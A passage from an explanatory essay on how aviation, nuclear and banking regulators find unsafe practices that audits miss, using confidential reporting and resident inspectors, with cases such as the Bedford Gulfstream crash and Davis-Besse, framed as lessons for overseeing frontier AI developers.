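# How safety regulators detect unsafe practice that formal oversight misses, and what carries over to frontier AI developers

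## Why checks on rules and records miss how work is done

Regulators of hazardous industries control risk largely through written rules. An airline, a nuclear plant or a bank gets its licence by showing that it meets the rules, and inspectors return periodically to check whether it still does. But staff can routinely break the rules for years while their organisation passes every inspection, and the habit may become known only after an accident. Since the 1970s, regulators of aviation, nuclear power and banking have developed other ways to find such habits. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

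A small American flight operation shows how far practice can depart from written procedure. On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet overran a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This device holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer's checklist includes a test of the controls for free movement before takeoff, which would have exposed the lock at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that this crew had skipped the complete test before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

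Their company, SK Travel, had passed both of its safety audits. An outside auditor approved it under a voluntary industry code in 2010 and again, at a higher level, in 2012. In the second audit, the auditor confirmed that the company's checklists agreed with the aircraft's manual and that the captain's annual simulator test covered their proper use. The auditor watched no flight, because the company had none scheduled during the visit. SK Travel's own operations manual required pilots to complete every checklist and warned that anyone who wilfully ignored procedures could lose his job. The chief pilot was responsible for enforcing this, and he was one of the two pilots skipping the test.

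The comparison of SK Travel's checklists with the Gulfstream manual was a *compliance check*, which tests an organisation's documents, records or equipment against a written requirement. An *audit* is a broader, structured examination against stated criteria by the organisation's own staff, a third party or a regulator, though it may consist of little more than compliance checks. *Surveillance* is a regulator's continuing observation of an organisation it has licensed or approved. An *unsafe practice* is a regular way of working that adds risk and either departs from the written rules or isn't covered by them. Leaving out the control test 98% of the time was a practice rather than an isolated error.

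Outsiders can learn of trouble through near misses and whistleblowers. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Bedford crash could have been a near miss. The NTSB calculated that the pilots could have stopped on the pavement if they had braked and cut power within about 11 seconds of the captain first saying that the lock was on. A *whistleblower* is a person who discloses an organisation's wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, usually against the organisation's wishes. A whistleblower was unlikely at SK Travel because it employed only three people, two of whom were the pilots.

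### How practice leaves the rules

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, gave one of the two standard accounts of how work departs from written rules. He based it on an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The accident had many immediate causes, most of them small. The course page *Rasmussen and practical drift* lists an error by the helicopter pilots, a partial failure of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, poor communication with controllers aboard a radar plane, and fighter pilots who mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook blamed *practical drift*, his term for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. People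 take a shortcut that works, nothing bad follows, and they repeat it until the repetition makes it legitimate. Everyone involved had behaved much as organisational theory would predict, and this disturbed Snook more than a single culprit would have.

The Gulfstream's recorder showed a pattern that looks very like drift. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the takeoffs on which the crew did any part of the test: two complete tests and 16 partial ones in 176 takeoffs, the last of which was the crash. The crew did at least a partial test on seven of the first ten takeoffs, but on only one of the sixty from the 48th to the 107th. The NTSB could not interview the pilots, so it inferred an explanation from research on other crews: people come to see a test that never finds anything as pointless, and put their effort elsewhere. It added that airline pilots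 keep meeting new colleagues and need the standard procedure to work together, whereas in a small operation, two people who fly almost exclusively with each other can drift together without noticing.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of misconduct when she chose to study the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which managers seemed to have broken rules to keep a schedule. She found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The fault lay in the O-rings, rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature was 36°F, and their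 managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

The standard had moved. The design allowed for no joint failures, yet O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*. Each time, engineers studied the damage and proposed a remedy, managers formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. The next review then started from the level of damage that the last one had accepted. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) named this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard because no harm has followed. Alaska White of New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority quotes a booster programme manager's explanation that O-ring erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

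Practical drift and normalisation of deviance are different problems, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In Snook's account of drift, the written rule stays the same while the work moves away from it, so an observer who knows the rule and sees the work can spot the gap. At NASA, the paperwork changed along with the work. Staff followed every prescribed procedure, according to the magazine Astronomy's summary of Vaughan's finding, so an inspector comparing conduct with procedure would have found the files in order. Those same files, properly reviewed and signed, contained the evidence of danger. Seeing it meant comparing the damage NASA now accepted with the damage its designers had once been willing to accept, which is not part of a compliance check. Insiders were also unlikely to raise the alarm, because people seldom report what seems normal, and conduct that looks deviant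 from outside can become normal to the people doing it, as Vaughan put it in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

Neither account alone explains why the movement is so often toward danger. The engineer Jens Rasmussen explained it in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) by picturing the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary, and staff push it away from the second. People also vary their methods a little every day, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. The two steady pushes and this random variation together produce a net movement toward the third boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps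 it up.

Rasmussen also explained why nobody notices. Designers of hazardous systems build in several independent protections, so a lapse in one has no visible effect, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on shortcuts by others that the person cannot see. The Bedford crash fits this closely. A crew that remembers to release the gust lock loses nothing by skipping the control test. If the crew forgets the lock and also skips the test, a mechanical interlock is supposed to keep the throttles from opening far enough for takeoff. On the night of the crash the interlock did not do so, and the pilots had already skipped the test that would have revealed the locked controls.

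Not every departure from procedure is a danger sign, because rules for complicated work are incomplete and some are bad. Rasmussen pointed out that practically nobody follows instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rule". He added that nuclear plant operators' violations often look rational given their workload. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes two safety researchers who go further, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Dekker held that as many deviations may precede a safe outcome as precede an accident, and that investigators find the deviation afterwards because they look for it. Hollnagel thought that drift normally leads to success, as people learn to handle what the rule-writers did not foresee.

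Airline data give them some support. The NTSB cites a programme that does not penalise crews, in which observers on more than 20,000 flights between 1996 and 2013 recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of them. If half of all flights contain a departure and hardly any crash, an inspector can learn very little from a departure alone. But departures are not harmless, because the NTSB also cites industry data showing that they substantially raise the chance of further crew errors. It is more useful to ask whether the departure removes a protection and whether anything replaces it. A mechanic who reorders two steps because the manual has them backwards is correcting a faulty rule, whereas the Gulfstream crew's omission corrected nothing.

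### Five reasons a compliance check misses practice

Compliance inspectors mostly read records, look at a sample, and announce their visits in advance. Staff behave differently when inspectors are watching. Some dangerous habits also break no rule, so inspectors have no standard to check them against.

Records describe what an organisation intends, plus whatever its staff chose to write down. Nobody at SK Travel logged a skipped control test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had also relied on documents before the same accident. It accepted the Gulfstream's interlock after reviewing engineering drawings, without a functional test. Gulfstream intended the interlock to hold the throttle levers to 6 degrees of travel when the gust lock was on. The drawings complied, but when investigators tested the interlock on nine in-service G-IVs after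 the crash, the levers moved between about 18 and 24 degrees. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to detect the fault as a contributing cause.

Even a perfect check against the rules will miss an unsafe practice that the rules don't cover. Airlines commonly have one pilot read each checklist item aloud while the other confirms it, which makes an omission easy to notice. A pilot who had flown with the Bedford captain told investigators that the captain had memorised the checklists and did not normally ask for them. SK Travel's manual required the checklists but did not specify how pilots should carry them out, and the auditors' code did not require it to. An auditor could therefore have watched pilots run through the checklists silently from memory and had no finding to record. The NTSB asked the code's owner to change the standard.

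Advance notice of a visit gives an organisation time to tidy its files and, if it wishes, to choose what inspectors will see. SK Travel's empty flight schedule in 2012 left its auditors no flights to observe, though there is no sign that the company arranged this. In *The Safety Space and Practical Drift*, the aviation consultant Bob Baron (2016) wrote that external audits and FAA inspections are among the few occasions when an organisation comes close to doing everything by the book, and that it drifts back afterwards. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurements, but field trials since 2012 have directly compared announced and unannounced visits.

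Even an unannounced inspection can change how a crew behaves, because the crew can see the inspector in the cockpit. The captain's record hints at how strong this effect can be. According to the 2012 audit, his annual simulator tests verified that he used checklists properly, but he hardly used them on his own aircraft. The NTSB therefore thought that even an auditor on board might not have discovered the extent of the crew's habits.

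Sampling is the one limit that lends itself to arithmetic. The figures here are invented. Suppose that staff take a shortcut in 2% of operations and an inspector watches 50 operations at random. Each has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 36%. The inspector therefore sees the shortcut at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

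Now let the staff behave better under observation and cut the shortcut to 0.2% of operations. The probability falls to

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%.

The inspector would need to watch about 150 operations in the first case and about 1,500 in the second to have a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut. These figures hold only if the shortcut is spread evenly. If only one night shift takes it and the inspector visits by day, she won't see it however many operations she watches. A check of records will also miss the shortcut, whatever the sample size, if the records never show it.

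At Bedford, the habit was present in 98% of takeoffs, so by the same arithmetic an auditor watching a single ordinary flight would almost certainly have seen it. The practice stayed hidden because no auditor watched one, not because of sampling. Even if an auditor had been aboard, the pilots might have behaved differently.

The recorder had been on every flight, but nobody at the company was reading its data. After the accident, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the industry's trade body, to use such data to find out how common the omission was. NBAA published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). According to Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non Compliance*, crews had done an incomplete control test or none at all before nearly 18% of 144,000 flights. The Bedford crew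 was therefore far worse than its peers, but many other crews also skipped all or part of the test. The recorder data did not show why, and the reasons remained unknown.

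## From 1974: confidential reports from pilots and controllers

Pilots and air traffic controllers see far more ordinary operations than any inspector can. But in the early 1970s, an American pilot who told the FAA about a mistake was admitting it to the agency that could fine him or suspend his licence. *Confidential reporting* removes this deterrent by letting staff report hazards or their own errors to a body that conceals their identities. The FAA set up such a scheme in 1975, five months after a plane crashed on an approach where another airline's crew had earlier narrowly avoided the same accident.

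### The approach to runway 12

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. When the aircraft was 44 nautical miles from Dulles and level at 7,000 feet, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The captain took 1,800 feet from the approach chart as the altitude for the descent, and the first officer started down at once. Minutes later, in cloud, the aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles. All 92 people aboard died.

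The 1,800 feet applied only much closer to the airport. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) traced the premature descent to a misunderstanding over the phrase "cleared for the approach". Pilots under radar control assumed that a controller would add an altitude limit if the pilots could not safely descend all the way. Controllers assumed that a pilot navigating by radio beacons was responsible for his own height above the ground. Their handbook required an altitude limit only for a "radar arrival" but did not define the term, and the NTSB concluded that the handbook allowed controllers not to treat Flight 514 as one.

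The chart made the error easier to make. Its side view of the descent began only at the last fix before the runway and gave 1,800 feet there. The plan view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on an earlier leg, which ended at a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed this figure on the way down, discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance overrode it. The NTSB thought the chart should have warned him.

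An inspector checking the flight against the rules would have found very little wrong. The crew were qualified, the aircraft's maintenance followed approved procedures, and the radio beacons passed a flight check after the crash. The controller's training may also have been in order, since witnesses said his group had received instruction on this approach in July 1974, though he and 18 colleagues said they had had no formal training on it. The danger arose because pilots and controllers each followed the procedure as they understood it, but understood it differently, and it took people who flew the approach to discover this.

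One crew had discovered it about six weeks earlier. In January 1974 another US airline had started an internal programme that let pilots report safety incidents anonymously, and had promised not to punish them. In October a crew reported that, after receiving the same clearance, they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, before reaching Round Hill. They landed safely and noticed the mistake only when they rechecked the chart afterwards.

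In response to the report, the airline's representative contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, and understood that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. The airline also asked several of its own pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to make a recommendation to the FAA. It sent a notice to its own crews, reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. Other airlines' crews did not get the notice, and despite the informal understanding with the tower, a controller cleared Flight 514 for the approach at 44 miles.

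The FAA had also received warnings by letter. The US Air Force questioned the procedure in 1967, and TWA wrote in July 1970 that the confusion was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent controllers a notice telling them to guard against misinterpretation, but it cancelled the notice six months later. At the public hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known the procedure could be misunderstood. According to other testimony, few reports came from individuals because the FAA had no formal system for reporting dangerous procedures around airports and because people feared punishment. The anonymous programme had overcome that fear, but only inside one company. A national scheme had to overcome it too, and also get the lesson to everyone else who flew the approach.

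### How NASA handles a report

The FAA began its programme on 30 April 1975 and at first invited people to report to it directly. In August it handed the work to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA reasoned that a third party could guarantee anonymity and would therefore receive more information. NASA does not license pilots and cannot penalise them.

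Anyone may report, including mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew, on paper or online. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first screens the report for information about crimes, which it passes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and about accidents, which it passes to the NTSB and the FAA. It leaves the names attached to both. All other reports stay confidential. At least two analysts read each one to identify the hazard, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and they can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes details that could identify anyone else in the story, then adds the report to a database that the public can search.

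If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, which may be the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA (2021) counted 18 alerts and similar notices in 2020 on aircraft systems, such as brakes locked on takeoff, and 11 on navigation, such as database errors. NASA cannot order a repair, because the ASRS has no operational authority of its own, as NASA's *Program Outputs* explains. According to an early edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, between 24% and 36% of alerts received a response each year from 1999 to 2006. In every year, manufacturers replied less often than other recipients. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

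A reporter gets two separate protections, which people often call "immunity" without distinguishing them. Under the first, which concerns evidence, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports, and says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

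The other protection matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. Suppose that a pilot strays from his assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA may investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
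- The FAA has not found him in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known of it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who has used the waiver once cannot count on it again for five years.

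The ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which the Air Charter Safety Foundation publishes for smaller operators, gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025.

### Reports to the airline, with the regulator in the room

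Removing names makes the ASRS somewhat less useful, because once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can go back to the crew, retrain them or check whether their airline fixed the fault. The FAA first described a second programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in a circular in January 1997. It gives employees less anonymity so that their reports can be acted on. They report to their own company, and a committee that includes an FAA inspector decides what to do.

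The company, usually a union and the FAA sign an agreement, and each appoints one member of the event review committee. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee works by consensus, which means every member can accept a decision, even if some don't think it is the best one. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The committee can require corrective action such as training or counselling, and an employee who fails to complete it loses the protection. It can also recommend changes to the company's procedures. The company may refuse these, but the programme's manager must record the refusal and the reason.

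The committee must exclude reports that appear to involve a crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. The FAA may use the entire report as evidence, and the company may use it for discipline. The committee also excludes reports of reckless conduct, events outside the employee's job and intentional violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. It may exclude a repeated violation if it has already accepted and corrected a similar one by the same person. When the committee excludes a report on these other grounds, the FAA member passes on only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and other FAA staff must investigate without the report. A 2018 law, reprinted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, favors acceptance by presuming that a report is valid until the committee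 has reviewed it.

The programme's most disputed decision followed the death of a contract mechanic at El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006. The mechanic was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day the pilots asked for protection under their airline's programme, and the committee accepted their report. An FAA inspector who thought they had disregarded safety complained to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The resulting audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), found that the FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline and had given the inspector's confidential statement to the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters. The committee that reviewed the other mechanics' request for protection rejected it.

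The auditors argued that the programme should never accept reports of accidents, because its purpose is to find out what the authorities would not otherwise learn, and they investigate accidents anyway. They also found that the FAA had never properly defined the "intentional disregard for safety" that disqualified a report. More broadly, they complained that the FAA learned too little from the programme. The reports stayed on the airlines' computers, and FAA headquarters got quarterly summaries that it did not analyse for trends. One airline's summary gave a count of 310 reports and listed three safety improvements, but did not describe the other reports. A hazard that several airlines had each met once could therefore go unnoticed nationally, much as the Dulles approach had in 1974. The confidentiality rules also prevented the auditors from examining the reports.

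The FAA accepted seven of the eight recommendations in full. It said that at least 60% of the ASRS reports from airline employees were also ASAP reports, so NASA was already examining many of them, and it promised a central system for trend analysis by the end of 2010. It refused to exclude accidents from ASAP, arguing that employees who trusted the programme and had to report within 24 hours might be more candid there than in an interview with investigators. The DOT Office of Inspector General rejected this argument, saying that aviation professionals know they must be candid with a federal investigator. The testimony about fear of punishment after the 1974 crash suggests that the FAA was right on this point, though it did not compare ASAP reports with statements made in interviews.

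The FAA also promised to revise its guidance by the end of 2010. The trade publication AIN (2017) reported that the agency was still working on a third draft in March 2017, and the new circular was issued in March 2020. It defines reckless and intentional conduct but still does not list accidents among the grounds for exclusion.

### What reports cannot show

The number of reports about a hazard depends on how often it occurs and on what share of the people who meet it report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 near collisions happen around one airport and crews report 10% of them, while 50 happen around another and crews report 60%. The first airport produces 20 reports and the second 30, so the second looks worse although it has a quarter of the events. NASA warns that its own data have this bias and that nobody can fully measure it. It does claim that the number of reports sets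 a minimum for the number of events, but this depends on the reports being accurate, and NASA states in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports to the programmes that the Air Charter Safety Foundation supports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the violations in them fell from six to none. The foundation listed winter weather, better training and better compliance as possible reasons, but added that people may have been reporting less. A regulator who took the fall as good news could therefore be rewarding people for not reporting.

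Reports also depend on someone noticing a problem. The October 1974 crew reported their descent because they looked at the chart again and were alarmed. If they had put it away after landing, they would have remembered a bumpy but normal arrival. When everyone in a group shares a practice, like skipping the control test at Bedford, nobody notices that it is wrong. Reports are therefore a good way to find traps that surprise people, such as an ambiguous clearance, but a poor way to find habits that everyone is used to.

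### The dispute over immunity

Supporters of protection say that it brings out information that people would withhold if they feared punishment. Their best evidence comes from airlines where pilots came to doubt the protection. Delta's pilots left their ASAP in December 2006, after the airline began requiring extra flight checks of some pilots who had reported. They returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. Pilots at American, Comair and US Airways also withdrew in disputes over what the airline could do to someone who had reported. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, many pilots regarded even additional training as a punishment. These withdrawals show how quickly a reporting channel can close, but nobody appears to have measured how many hazards went unreported while the channels were closed.

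People who run the ASRS also dispute that reporters are mainly after immunity. An official of the system told AOPA that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with an infraction. This shows that many people report with nothing to gain. But up to 58% of reports do involve an infraction, and the figure doesn't show how many of those would have been filed without the waiver.

Critics reply that protection can shelter people who keep breaking the rules, and the audit gave them some support. In 2005, five of ten pilot review committees told the FAA that outsiders saw the process as a "get out of jail free" giveaway, though only two of twelve reported this in 2006 and one of four in 2007. Information about a runway incident at Chicago O'Hare had been lost because an airline's programme accepted the report and kept it secret. The same problems also kept recurring. At the start of 2006, one airline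 named missed checklist items as its most serious events and promised to emphasise them in retraining, but they appeared again in the next two quarterly reports. Airlines disclose their own violations through a separate scheme, and in 2008 an independent review team warned that accepting repeat disclosures there would weaken the incentive to comply.

The auditors found the same kinds of violation recurring at an airline, but without access to the reports they could not say whether the same pilots were responsible. They did establish that FAA inspectors saw the repeated entries and forwarded them without asking why the airline's remedy had failed. Punishing the pilots who reported would not have fixed that, and it might well have ended the reports that revealed it.

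Both schemes withhold protection from deliberate violations, which limits what they can learn about unsafe practice. A pilot who skips a check because it never finds anything usually does so deliberately. If he admits the habit in an ASAP report, the committee should exclude the report, and the FAA member will tell colleagues enough to open an investigation. Protecting him might reveal many more such habits, but it would also make the charge of amnesty more justified. For now he is safer telling NASA, which will return the strip that identifies him and keep no copy. He would have no waiver, but the FAA would have to learn of the habit from someone else.

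## From 1978: inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and large banks

People do not report a habit that everyone around them shares, and a visiting inspector rarely stays long enough to see it. A regulator can instead use a *resident inspector*, an employee who works permanently at a site the regulator oversees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, began doing this in 1978. Federal supervisors also keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. In both industries, on-site inspectors have missed some dangers, and regulators have recognised others without making anyone correct them.

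### How the programme began

Until 1978 the NRC inspected plants from five regional offices. Inspectors visited each operating reactor about twice a month, for two to five days at a time. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) estimated that these inspectors spent about a quarter of their working time on inspection. They spent only about a fifth of that inspection time watching people work, or about two hours in a forty-hour week, and the rest reading documents.

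The NRC's predecessor had already begun testing another approach in June 1974, using two inspectors who between them covered four nearby reactor sites, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The inspectors spent more time on site and learned more about the plants. The NRC then compared four arrangements: an inspector near each cluster of sites, a full-time inspector at every site, inspection around the clock, and inspection around the clock with constant monitoring of the control room. It chose a full-time inspector at every site, which would more than double the time on site for about 30% more money. It also recognised that this choice carried the greatest risk to inspectors' objectivity, because each inspector, usually working alone, would deal with the plant's staff every day.

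The NRC wanted 22 resident inspectors in place by the end of September 1978 but had only eight. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that July the commissioners approved at least two residents for most sites. The additional inspectors were to spend nearly all their time watching work and checking equipment themselves. By 1981 every operating site had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

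The first residents spent 53% of their working time on inspection, about twice the share that regional inspectors did. They could have done more, but some spent over 15% of their time fetching mail from distant post offices. They also made more surprise visits during evening and night shifts, which regional inspectors seldom saw. Plant operators welcomed the residents and admitted that people are more careful when someone is watching, but would not say that residents made the plants safer. A resident therefore affects behaviour as an auditor in a cockpit does, except that staff may find it harder to stay on their best behaviour for years than for one flight.

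### What residents see and how the NRC grades it

Federal rules give resident inspectors far more access than most auditors get. A plant's owner must give them an office and the same "immediate unfettered access" as a regular employee once they pass the usual identity, security and radiation controls. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. Residents walk around without an escort, find documents themselves and sit in on the plant's daily meetings.

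On a typical day a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' log and watches them adjust the plant. She may then walk through part of the site, observe a test or repair, and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. She also checks the plant's corrective action records, in which staff log problems and what they did about them. Workers can also bring allegations to her.

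The NRC tells inspectors to put watching work ahead of reviewing records. But NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) explains that inspectors see only small samples, which they choose by risk rather than at random. This makes good use of limited time, but it works badly where the NRC has wrongly judged a danger to be unlikely.

When an inspector finds a fault, the NRC first decides whether it is minor. It gives anything more serious a colour. For many reactor faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core, averaged over a year:

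- green: by less than 1 in 1,000,000
- white: by between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000
- yellow: by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000
- red: by more than 1 in 10,000

Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 6 in 100,000 a year while it is broken (the figures here are invented). If it stays broken for one month, the increase over the year is a twelfth of that, or 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. A green finding leaves the plant on the ordinary inspection schedule, though the owner must still fix the fault. The NRC generally responds to white, yellow and red findings with extra inspections, in proportion to the risk, to find out why the fault occurred. In the worst cases it can order the plant to shut down.

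Minor faults go to the plant's own corrective action programme. The NRC forbids inspectors and regional managers to track them or look for trends, although a resident inspector may include them in a twice-yearly check of whether the plant has spotted its own trends. This keeps inspectors from building a case out of trivia, but it makes drift harder for them to detect, because a shortcut that is harmless on any one day usually looks minor, and its significance depends on how often people take it. The NRC relies mostly on the plant to notice such patterns.

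### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, during a refuelling outage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, workers found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and some of it had leaked from a cracked nozzle in the lid. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. The lining was not designed to do this, and if it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

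Resident inspectors had worked at the plant for about two decades, and signs of the leak had been visible for several years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging the air monitor filters in the reactor building, so workers changed the filters every few days instead of monthly. They also had to clean deposits off the building's air coolers repeatedly. During the refuelling outage in 2000, a resident inspector was shown a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, which the GAO reprinted in its 2004 review. NRC inspectors knew of several of these signs but did not grasp their importance or pass on all they knew. The regional office considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

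The inspectors also shared a mistaken belief with their agency. In 1993 the industry had concluded that plants would detect a leaking nozzle long before it seriously damaged the lid, and the NRC had agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Only two similar cases were known, both from 1987. To an inspector who believed that leaks would be detected early, rust on the lid looked like a cleaning problem. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the three causes that the NRC's task force on the accident named: the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had not followed up experience at other plants; FirstEnergy had not ensured that safety problems got proper attention; and the NRC had not put together information it already had.

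Although NRC staff did not know about the hole, they knew that Davis-Besse's nozzles might be cracked, and they did not use their power to make FirstEnergy inspect them promptly. After another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its outage the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then settled for a shutdown on 16 February 2002, almost seven weeks after the deadline. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had strongly influenced the decision.

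Senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC made owners inspect vessel lids regularly, trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion, and changed how it collected and used news of faults at other plants. These changes would probably catch another corroded lid, but it is much harder to say whether they would catch a different danger that everyone had ruled out.

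One change was aimed more broadly at *safety culture*. This means how an organisation's staff treat safety in their daily decisions, for example whether they stop work when they are unsure. From 2006, the NRC assessed it mainly through the faults its inspectors found. After grading a fault, inspectors asked whether a weakness such as poor decision-making had contributed to it, and several faults with the same weakness could bring more scrutiny. The NRC could also ask a plant with serious problems for an independent assessment of its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, inspectors reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations, and it was 2009 before the NRC said it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had corrected its organisational problems.

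This method infers attitudes from faults that inspectors have already found, so it provides little evidence about a plant where they find few, such as Davis-Besse before 2002. Independent assessors can ask workers about their attitudes directly, but the NRC normally turns to such assessments only after it has seen trouble.

### Examiners inside banks

American bank supervisors also assign examiners full time to the largest banks, often with desks in the building. The FAA later placed inspectors in Boeing's factories, and in 2026 Anthropic compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to bank examiners.

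Bank examiners can observe less directly than resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, who can see physical problems such as rust. Examiners read internal reports, test the bank's calculations and question its managers, so they depend heavily on the people they are examining. The NRC publishes its residents' assessments in quarterly reports, but a bank's ratings and the formal criticisms it receives are normally confidential, so depositors and investors can't use them to put pressure on the bank.

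In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the country's largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which drew on interviews with the bank's staff, describes supervisors who deferred to the banks they oversaw, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information. This deference made them less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. The New York Fed also had a habit of seeking consensus, so an examiner with a concern had to persuade many colleagues, and the concern grew weaker at each step. The staff spoke with hindsight, which makes missed warnings seem clearer than they were, but they were criticising their own institution and had little reason to invent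 its faults.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 left a more detailed record. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. When depositors learned of the losses, they withdrew their money faster than the bank could raise it. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of its own supervision within seven weeks (Federal Reserve, 2023). He called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" but also blamed the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

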